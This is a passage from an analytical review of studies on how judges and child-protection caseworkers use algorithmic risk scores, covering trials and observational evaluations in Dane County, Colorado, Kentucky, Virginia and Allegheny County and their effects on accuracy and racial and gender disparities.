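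The trial could also have missed a small benefit. Suppose the printout changed the judge's decision in 4% of cases, and three quarters of those changes were for the better. The error rate would fall by two percentage points. With about 945 cases in each group and an error rate near 30%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the trial would probably not have detected that fall.

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap. In the raw counts, the gap between women's and men's rates of signature bonds grew from 5.5 to 12.0 percentage points. Nearly all the change among women came from 154 non-white women, whose rate rose from 79% to 92%, while the rate for white women stayed at 79%. With so few people in the group, the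 rise could easily be due to chance.

The wider gap, even if real, isn't obviously unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool that ignores gender can overstate women's risk of reoffending. A judge who treats a woman with a score of 4 more leniently than a man with the same score may be correcting for that. Someone who wants equal error rates might accept this, though someone who wants equal treatment at equal scores would object.

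The trial also covers very few decision-makers. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, say that its analysis evaluates only one judge, although Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. More cases would make the estimate for that judge more precise but would give no information about other judges. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while a minority did not. A trial's result could therefore differ considerably depending on which kind of judge took part.

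The philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded the scientists who produced the PSA, according to the Access to Justice Lab, the Harvard group that led the trial. Arnold Ventures also paid for part of Imai and colleagues' work. Imai and colleagues nonetheless found that the PSA had little overall effect, and concluded that its recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is very harmful.

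The county's policy manager announced in a memo that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Screening teams in Colorado

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. Workers often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong, and failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

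Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers, with at least one supervisor, went through the new reports. They had to decide unanimously whether to send an investigator, and they sent one for about 30% of reports. The trial randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. In one group, a team member could look up a score for each child after someone had read the allegation aloud, while in the other the screen showed no score. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The main analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 reports.

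The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with the agency, and its inputs included no information about the new allegation. Workers knew this. Their managers encouraged them to consult the score but did not require it. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

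Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a fall of 0.034 from an average of 0.166 per child. An earlier draft put the fall at 29%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the way of combining them. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not registered this test.

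The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate within each range of scores, not by following the score. They sent out about as many investigators as before, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Investigators found that the child had an injury in 6% of visits without the tool and about 11% with it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising families who didn't need a visit.

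Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams that had the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that compared the present allegation with the family's past. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Perhaps the score summarised years of records and so left teams more time to think about the recent events. The evidence for this is indirect, and the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. But a temporary fault hid the score in 11% of the treatment group's cases, and those children did no better than the comparison group.

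This is awkward for anyone who evaluates a tool by measuring overrides. The formula for the court's release rate treated every decision as either following the advice or departing from it. In Colorado, the rate of investigation at each score barely changed, so an auditor tracking agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect. An auditor who tested only the score would have found that it predicted harm fairly well, but would have missed that it could help workers find injured children at both low and high scores.

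The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the algorithm, children would probably have done no better than they did with the teams in charge, although the estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart. The rule would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own. Here human discretion seems to have made the decisions more equal, whereas in the worked example uneven overrides caused the gap. No agency has tried the rule. It would break state law, which requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score and doesn't allow one based on a score alone.

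The evaluation has close ties to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial. The implementing partner also made a coding error in the randomisation, so Grimon and Mills had to leave some children out and adjust for family size. However, they measured harm with statewide hospital records that the developers could not access, which makes it less likely that anyone tuned the tool to do well on that measure.

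### Black children in the Colorado trial

Without the tool, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a black child than another child. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 43 points, and with the tool it fell by 40 points, to almost nothing. Grimon and Mills suggest that seeing a low score led workers to compare a black child with other low-risk children when they might otherwise have relied on a stereotype. They found no sign that black children with low scores came to more harm as a result, but they had too little data to detect such harm reliably.

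These changes are very large, but they come from very few children. The sample included 170 black children, just under 4%. When the researchers divided them by score and by access to the tool, one group had only 23. The agency had no record of race for another 29% of the sample, and the main analysis counts those children as not black. The result is statistically significant when the researchers split the scores at the median, but it is smaller and not significant in the analysis they registered in advance, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20. It also loses significance when they add information on race from hospital records.

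The trial measured disparities in harm as well as in investigations. When teams had no score, girls and black, Hispanic and low-income children had worse values on the hospital index than other children. Access to the score appeared to reduce these four disparities by 55% to 82%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant at conventional levels. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the disparities taken together, which the researchers later traced to how a software command handled their variables.

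### Northampton County and a third agency

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a risk score in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The agency later received fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score had widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

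Fewer new reports could mean that children were safer, which is how Baron interprets the result in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* But placements also rose, and nobody will report parents for neglecting a child at home if the child now lives with a foster family. That could explain some of the fall. To check, researchers could see whether reports also fell among children who stayed at home.

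The scores could also create the feedback described in models of performative prediction. According to Baron, a high score means the model predicts that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. If showing that score to a supervisor makes removal more likely, the county's later records will make the model look more accurate than it was. Colorado's tool predicts the same kind of event.

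In the StateScoop article, Baron calls the tool "our model". He may mean only that his team worked with it, but the phrase leaves it unclear how independent the evaluation was.

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman (2022) tested a similar tool in another child protection agency. According to Grimon and Mills, access to the score slightly shortened team discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat. The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on children because of disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomisation.

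The method matters because families often come back. That trial randomised whether each team had the tool on a given day, so a family could be in the comparison group in March and have a score in June. If the chance of getting a score is one half each time, a family that starts without one and returns twice has a 75% chance of getting one. The comparison still works for the first decision, but by the time researchers count injuries a year later, most returning families in both groups have had a score, and any difference between the groups has shrunk. Grimon and Mills avoided this by fixing each household's assignment.

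### Why the responses differed

| | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues | Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five workers | Supervisors | Teams |
| What they had to decide | Whether to investigate a new report | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Whether to investigate a new report |
| How they responded | As many investigations as before, but of different children | More placements and services at the highest scores | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigations |
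| Later effect on children | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer new reports of maltreatment | Too little data to tell |

Placements most plausibly differed because people saw the score at different stages. The Colorado teams could only choose whether to send an investigator, who then decided without access to the tool whether to recommend services or foster care. In Northampton, supervisors saw the score and could give a family more attention before decisions about services and placement were made.

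But the two results may not differ. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the tool could have cut the proportion of children entering foster care by as much as a third or raised it by as much as a half. An increase in placements like Northampton's could fall within that range.

Differences in the work itself likely explain the different responses to high scores. In Colorado, the agency had within the previous year investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and many high-scoring children already had an open case, so another visit might have added little. A supervisor deciding how closely to follow a family has more ways to respond to a high score than a team deciding only whether to send an investigator.

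Working in a team may also have helped, but this is mostly conjecture. Team members can notice when one of them misreads a score, and Grimon and Mills found larger gains for some disadvantaged groups when teams were bigger. However, team size did not vary at random, and they could not detect any difference in the overall benefit. The Fitzpatrick trial also involved teams, but it had too little statistical power to support or weaken the idea.

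Discretion can't explain much of the contrast, since officials in both Colorado and Northampton could disregard the score. Pittsburgh's agency, by comparison, has a protocol that requires an investigation above a certain score. Northampton has also used a score more strictly, though perhaps not with the tool in the trial. According to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, a LehighValleyNews.com article, supervisors ran reports that a screener had already rejected through a model, and if the score was between one and eight, they could drop the matter without reading the file. A trial of that arrangement would test something much closer to automation.

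Workers' attitudes may also vary. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found from transcripts that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores, ignored middling ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

None of the trials assigned these features at random. The agencies differed in tool, stage, staff and local population, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. To do that, an agency could randomly choose whether to show each household's score to the screening team or to the investigators' supervisors.

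The two favourable trials also confirm each other less directly than they might seem to, because Northampton's improvement was in new reports and Colorado's was in hospital visits. In Colorado, new reports fell by about 5%, with a range from a fall of 17% to a rise of 8%. Grimon and Mills argue that new reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to be watching a family. If they are right, Northampton's result is weaker evidence that children were safer.

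### What "no evidence of widening" leaves open

When researchers find no evidence that a score widened a disparity, they may have measured the change precisely and found it close to zero, or they may have had too little data to detect a large change. The confidence interval shows which is the case. In the table, the ranges for the court are rough calculations from the published counts, and those for Colorado use the researchers' own standard errors. A positive change means a wider gap.

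| Gap | Without the score | Estimated change | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court: white lead in signature bonds | 3.9 points | −2.7 | −10.5 to +5.2 |
| Court: women's lead in signature bonds | 5.5 points | +6.6 | −2.3 to +15.5 |
| Colorado: black children's excess in investigations | 20.1 points | −13.0 | −34 to +8 |
| Colorado: black children's excess on the harm index | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.97 to +0.51 |

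In the court trial, the best estimate is that the racial gap narrowed, but the data are also compatible with a gap of about nine points, more than twice as wide as before, or a gap of more than six points in favour of non-white people. In Colorado, access to the tool might have eliminated the racial gap in investigations or increased it from 20 points to 28. The apparent worsening of the gender gap in the court is also uncertain, since the range for women's lead includes no change.

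These ranges are wide because a change in a gap combines the uncertainty of four rates, one for each of two groups with and without the score. The smallest group contributes most of the uncertainty. In a trial of 4,700 children where about 30% are investigated, the margin of error for a change in the racial gap is about 13 percentage points either way if 4% of the children are black. If half are black, which is the best case, the margin is about five points. For a rarer event, such as a foster-care placement that happens to 5% of children, the best-case margin is about 2.5 points, or half of the rate itself. Real margins are wider because siblings usually receive the same decision. Northampton's trial was about this size, with 4,752 referrals. Its finding of no evidence of wider disparities is reassuring about very large effects, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

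Grimon and Mills also interpret their results by imagining a policymaker who starts with no idea where the tool's effect on a disparity in harm lies between a 200% cut and a 200% increase, then updates that belief with the data. They conclude that the data mostly rule out a wider disparity for Hispanic children, girls and low-income children. This conclusion is reasonable if the starting assumption is, but a policymaker who already suspected the tool of bias would need more evidence. For black children, the same method leaves a probability of more than a quarter that the disparity widened.

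To show that a score does not widen a gap, researchers can set a limit beforehand on how much widening is tolerable, then check whether the whole range falls below it. With a limit of five points, Dane County's first-year data on race would have narrowly failed this test, because the range extends to 5.2. The Colorado data on investigations would have failed more clearly, even though the best estimate is that the tool removed more than half of the gap.

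## Before-and-after studies of tools in use

Most courts and agencies that adopt a risk score start using it for everyone on the same day. No officials are left working without it, so researchers have to use records to estimate what would have happened without the score. Their results are easier to doubt than those of a randomised trial, but the studies cover many more decisions, and some follow a tool for years.

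### How the comparisons work

Suppose a court's detention rate falls from 40% to 35% in the year it adopts a score. The score may be the reason, but the court may also have a new chief judge, or the police may have made fewer serious arrests. A researcher can deal with some of this by adding a comparison group of cases that the tool didn't cover. The estimate, known as a difference-in-differences, is

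change in the cases with the tool − change in the cases without it.

If detention fell by five percentage points in the set that adopted the tool and by three in the set that didn't, the estimated effect is a fall of two points. This estimate is right only if both sets would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can check whether the two changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have kept doing so.

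The other common design compares people on either side of a cutoff, as in the proposed test of the lending model. If a sentencing form recommends probation for anyone who scores 35 or less, a jump in prison sentences between scores of 35 and 36 measures the effect of the advice near that cutoff. The comparison can't show what the court would have done without the tool, because people on both sides of the cutoff have scores. It is also unreliable if something else changes at the same cutoff, or if officials adjust scores to move people across it.

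### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, as The Intercept (2020) reported. The requirement was part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration and its costs. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, if the risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, a sum that defendants must post to leave jail.

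Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. High-risk cases got no new recommendation, so they served as the comparison group. Among low- and moderate-risk cases, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50%.

Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy made them pay attention. To find out how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After allowing for the cases in which they hadn't, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

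A second check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge doesn't need software to see that such a person is low-risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a defendant commits a crime after a judge followed a recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation instead of the judge.

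The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so a fairness metric computed on the scores would not have shown this change. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so that case is harder to interpret.

An earlier working paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), looked at race in Kentucky's bail decisions. According to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the racial gap widened after the policy for two reasons. Judges overrode the advice for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, the same behaviour that made Tool 1 backfire in the worked example. Judges in whiter counties also followed the advice more often than judges elsewhere.

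The second reason applies even if each judge treats all defendants alike. Two hypothetical counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants. In the first, 900 are white and judges follow the lenient advice 80% of the time. In the second, 500 are white and judges follow it 50% of the time.

| | White defendants released without money bail | Black defendants released without money bail |
|---|---|---|
| First county | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
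| Second county | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both counties | 970 of 1,400 (69%) | 330 of 600 (55%) |

Each county treats its own defendants equally, but the state as a whole has a 14-point gap. An auditor who checked the judges one at a time would not detect this gap.

Megan Stevenson, the first to study the 2011 policy, drew attention to the difference between what such algorithms do in theory and in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that in early studies of pretrial tools, incarceration fell by much less than supporters had hoped, or not at all. This can happen even if lenient bail becomes much more common, because a defendant who would have paid money bail goes home under either decision.

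### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk assessments at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the aim was to keep many people with low scores out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) evaluated the policy in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, using both of the designs described above, and got different results from each.

Judges paid attention to the score. People who scored just inside the cutoff for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who scored just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still used a lot of discretion, and fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion were diverted.

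Stevenson and Doleac's difference-in-differences analysis compared defendants who were eligible for the assessment with those who weren't, before and after the change. For nonviolent offenders, it found no overall effect on incarceration or sentence length, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these effects cancelled out. Reoffending should have fallen if this had put the most dangerous people in prison, but the analysis found no robust evidence of a decline.

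They think the main reason is age. Young people reoffend more, so almost every risk assessment gives youth heavy weight. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less blameworthy. The table shows how much the assessment worsened the position of young defendants relative to older ones, and how much it would have if judges had always followed its recommendations.

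| | Actual change | Change if judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration, young relative to older | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length, young relative to older | +12% | +53% |

The judges had in mind a purpose of punishment that the score didn't measure, so evaluating them against predicted reoffending would count this leniency as a series of errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that research such as the New York bail simulation may therefore overestimate how often judges predict badly. The objection is weaker for bail, where the law gives judges fewer goals to balance, although a judge may be reluctant to jail a teenager there too.

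Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations. One was that prison might make people more likely to offend after release, offsetting the crimes it prevents during the sentence, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the assessment might have been too weak a predictor. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though they could sort many defendants by risk. It isn't clear how much of this risk information the judges already had.

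On race, they found no evidence that the assessment changed disparities across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because black defendants had higher scores. The rest of the increase came from the judges, who were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a black defendant with the same score. The judges' power to override the tool therefore protected young defendants from it, but also helped white defendants more than black ones.

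A separate assessment for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, for people with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically, so they could risk being lenient. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar, but here the protection worked against what the state's sentencing commission wanted.

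### Judges whose overrides help

Virginia's judges overrode the advice partly because they had other goals. A judge may also override it because she has information about the defendant that the tool lacks, and whether this improves her predictions depends heavily on the judge.

In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of these judges would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

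According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers went back to the case reports to find out what the better judges were doing. They looked for facts the algorithm lacked, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts made a model better at predicting the decisions of the better judges and worse at predicting those of the others. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

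The study had only 62 judges, so the better group is about six people. That is too few to establish what makes a good override in general, but enough to show that a court's average can mislead. A court that banned overrides because they do harm on average would also lose the ones that help. If it instead defended them by pointing to its best judges, it would keep many bad ones. To tell good overrides from bad, the court would need to track the outcomes of each judge's overrides, which is difficult when an override sends someone to jail.

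### The pooled evidence from courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review includes two attempts to combine the evidence. The first, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, pooled 22 observational studies. Defendants in courts with risk assessments had lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). Ratios of this size would bring an incarceration rate of 40% down to about 30%, and a reoffending rate of 30% down to about 27%.

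Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 40% to 30% would matter a great deal if the tools had caused it. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Kentucky shows how such bias could arise. A state that wants fewer people in jail may pass several reforms at once, including a risk score, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute their combined effect to the score.

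The second review, by Spencer Lawson and colleagues in 2024, covered 21 articles on race and ethnicity. It found little evidence that risk assessments had a disparate impact, but like the first review, it reported that good studies were scarce. The finding doesn't prove that the tools are harmless, because a tool that judges mostly ignore will look harmless in any comparison of this kind. In Virginia, statewide figures showed no change in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that used the score most.

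### Three studies of one screening tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has had more scrutiny than any other score in child protection, and the findings on race seem to conflict. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. About 13.5% of the county's residents are black, but more than half of the reports involve a black child. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, whatever the score.

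The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. An investigation is the default at the highest scores. The county has called these cases "mandatory", but staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before, reports involving black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20. Among these, black families had been 9.2 points more likely than white families to be investigated, and this gap shrank by 6 points. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, Grimon and Mills found that the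 gap narrowed mostly among children with low scores.

The gap in removals from home also fell, by about 1.7 points. For this estimate, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as the comparison group, because the tool did not influence whether the county investigated them. The result is significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual standard.

The county seems to have narrowed the gap partly by investigating more high-risk white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as a missed case if nobody investigated it and a child from the family entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for white families and 11% for black families. Some of this fall is automatic, because a report that leads to an investigation can't count as a missed case. Whether investigating more of these white families makes the system fairer depends on what an investigation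 does. If it brings help, white children had been missing out, but if it is mainly a burden, the county has spread that burden more evenly.

The second study, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), instead compares the decisions of workers who had the tool with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool without any human judgment. Following the tool alone, the county would have investigated 67.9% of black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who had the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

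The tool's gap depends on where the county would have set the cutoff. Stapleton and colleagues assumed that the county would investigate every child in the high-risk category, 58% of all children, while the workers investigated fewer than half. By their figures, the gap would be 11.7 points if the county investigated only the children whose scores triggered the default. That is still larger than the workers' gap, so the finding holds with either cutoff.

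Another of the team's results reversed after the county sent a corrected dataset. The team had just published a first version of this analysis, in which the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. When the team reran it on the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. The team no longer draws any conclusion about which is more accurate.

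In the third study, De-Arteaga and colleagues took advantage of a technical fault that fed the tool some wrong inputs for part of its first years. Workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low, and the researchers could compare it with the score workers should have seen.

The workers often made the right decision anyway. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30% of cases if the score was correct or too high, but nearly 60% if the true score was higher. These extra investigations were worthwhile by the agency's own standard, since more than half led it to provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had heard the original call, could still look up the family's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. A newer worker who has always had a score may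 be less able to notice when it is wrong.

They compared decisions before and after the launch and found that the tool had neither significantly reduced racial disparities nor made them worse. They also did not find the uneven overrides reported in Kentucky. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the default, investigations rose for both races, and slightly more for white families.

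### How all three can be right

| Study | What it compares | Black–white gap in investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Reports before and after the tool, 2010–2019 | 10.9 points before, 7.6 after |
| Stapleton and colleagues | The tool alone and workers using the tool, 2016–2018 | 17.9 points for the tool, 7.1 for workers |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Decisions before and after the tool, 2015–2017 | No significant change |

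A tool with a gap of 17.9 points can still reduce the gap in workers' decisions, as an invented county shows. Suppose 40% of reported black families and 25% of reported white families have high scores. Before the tool, workers investigate 70% of the high-scoring black families, 50% of the high-scoring white families and 30% of everyone else. They therefore investigate 46% of black families and 35% of white families, a gap of 11 points.

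The county then makes investigation the default for high scores. Workers now investigate 75% of high-scoring families, whatever their race, and still investigate 30% of the rest. The overall investigation rates for the two racial groups are now 48% and about 41%, a gap of about 7 points. If the county had taken the decision away from workers and investigated exactly the families with high scores, the rates would have been 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points.

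So the gap is smaller when workers use the tool than when either the workers or the tool decide alone. The tool's gap comes from differences in the families' records. The workers' original gap came partly from treating families with the same score differently, and the default removes that part. An agency would need to compare workers using the tool with the tool alone before taking discretion away from its staff, although Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss that comparison as purely theoretical because the county never meant to use the tool on its own.

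### Where the Allegheny studies do conflict

The real disagreement is over how much the gap changed. Stapleton and colleagues also report investigation rates from before the tool, but didn't highlight the comparison in their original paper because other things might have changed at the same time. In the corrected data, the gap fell by only 0.7 points, from 7.8 before the tool to 7.1 after. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate the change at 3.3 points, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

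The two studies found similar gaps after the launch, 7.6 and 7.1 points, but their baselines differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the baseline over more than six years, starting in 2010, while Stapleton and colleagues used the 19 months just before the launch, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. If the gap had already narrowed by 2015, using the longer baseline would credit the tool with an improvement that came before it.

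Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for such a trend and found no consistent one. When they compared each year with 2015, they saw a sharp drop in the year of the launch. But they note that the gap was smaller than usual in the spring of 2016, just before the tool arrived, and those months make up a larger part of the shorter baseline.

The studies also use different units. Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports, and a report with one black and one white sibling counts as black. Stapleton and colleagues count children, each under their own race, so larger families have more weight. Such choices can change the result a lot. In Stapleton and colleagues' first dataset, the gap fell by 2.3 points instead of 0.7. In Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), an earlier version of the Rittenhouse study, the reduction was 19% of the original gap, compared with 31% in the 2026 version.

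All of these estimates point towards a narrower gap, so the tool probably didn't make racial disparities in investigations much worse. How much it reduced them is still uncertain. Someone with access to the county's records could get a clearer answer by running both methods on the same families over the same months. Ideally, that person would be independent, since Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects.

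### Which effects last

Selbst and colleagues warned that people's first reactions to a tool may not last, and several of these studies cover enough time to check this. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the risk score less as time went on. In Allegheny, the overall racial gap in investigations narrowed when the county introduced the tool, but part of that reduction later disappeared. Among the reports with the highest scores, the reduction lasted.

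*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also reports an effect that faded. In a large county in the western United States, teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but, for technical reasons, not in the afternoon. Access to the score seemed to reduce investigations of low-risk families, mostly in the first months.

This is weak evidence, however. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences, but according to the limitations section, the researchers couldn't do one because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones before the tool arrived. The study therefore only compares mornings with afternoons, which differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Haim and Vaithianathan also didn't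 estimate effects by race, so their study can't help settle the dispute over Allegheny.

Only the change that came with a default lasted in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default produced much of the improvement, and they warn that a tool that only provides information may work differently. Albright's results from Kentucky also suggest that advice about what to do can change decisions more than a prediction does. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default unless the team gives reasons not to.

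The fault in Allegheny's software showed a drawback of a stronger default. Some families got the "mandatory" label only because of the wrong inputs. Workers investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. The other 43% of the mislabeled cases avoided an unnecessary investigation because staff could disagree with the label. A rule that made disagreeing harder would have led to more of these investigations.

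## Transcripts, interviews and case reports from agencies

Decision records show how often staff went against a score, but rarely why. To find out, researchers have to listen to staff at work or ask them afterwards. An agency's documents and interviews with its officials can also explain why it kept or dropped a tool. Most of these sources cover a single agency, so they can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

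### What caseworkers did with a score

The most detailed record comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran their trial of a child protection tool. The county filmed the meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Wildeman and his colleagues obtained verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. They grouped the workers' remarks into themes twice and settled any disagreements. They also timed the discussions and tested whether decisions tracked the tool's scores.

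A random subset of the reports went to teams that had the tool, which gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. The teams had to discuss the report and reach a view, then open the score and take it into account. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, by contrast, teams could look up the score as soon as someone had read out the allegation.

When the score matched the team's view, someone would say it "sounds about right" and the team would move on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision.

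Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as "useless". A team that couldn't decide about one family read its score of 8 as inconclusive too, although an 8 meant a predicted chance of removal below 5%. Even a 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen showed the predicted percentage for every score, but the workers only ever discussed the number out of 20.

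An auditor who averages a tool's errors over all its scores could therefore be misled. If staff act only on very high and very low scores, unequal errors in the middle do little harm, while a small difference between groups at the top of the scale could matter a lot.

### How they explained disagreement

Workers paid most attention to a score when it conflicted with their own judgment, but they usually tried to explain what was wrong with the score instead of reconsidering their decision. Some thought the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Others suspected that particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, had inflated the score. Workers also relied on information the tool didn't have, such as whether a counsellor was already helping the family or whether the person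 making the report was going through a bitter divorce.

Workers' best-founded complaint was that the score ignored the new allegation, as it was designed to do. Their other explanations were guesses. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model didn't use parents' criminal records, and one worker explained a low score by saying that the only thing on file was a drink-driving charge. Some teams made a game of guessing the score, and they consistently expected a long family history to raise it.

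The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both in favour of looking further into a family. In one, a team had planned to drop an ambiguous report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 prompted a worker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

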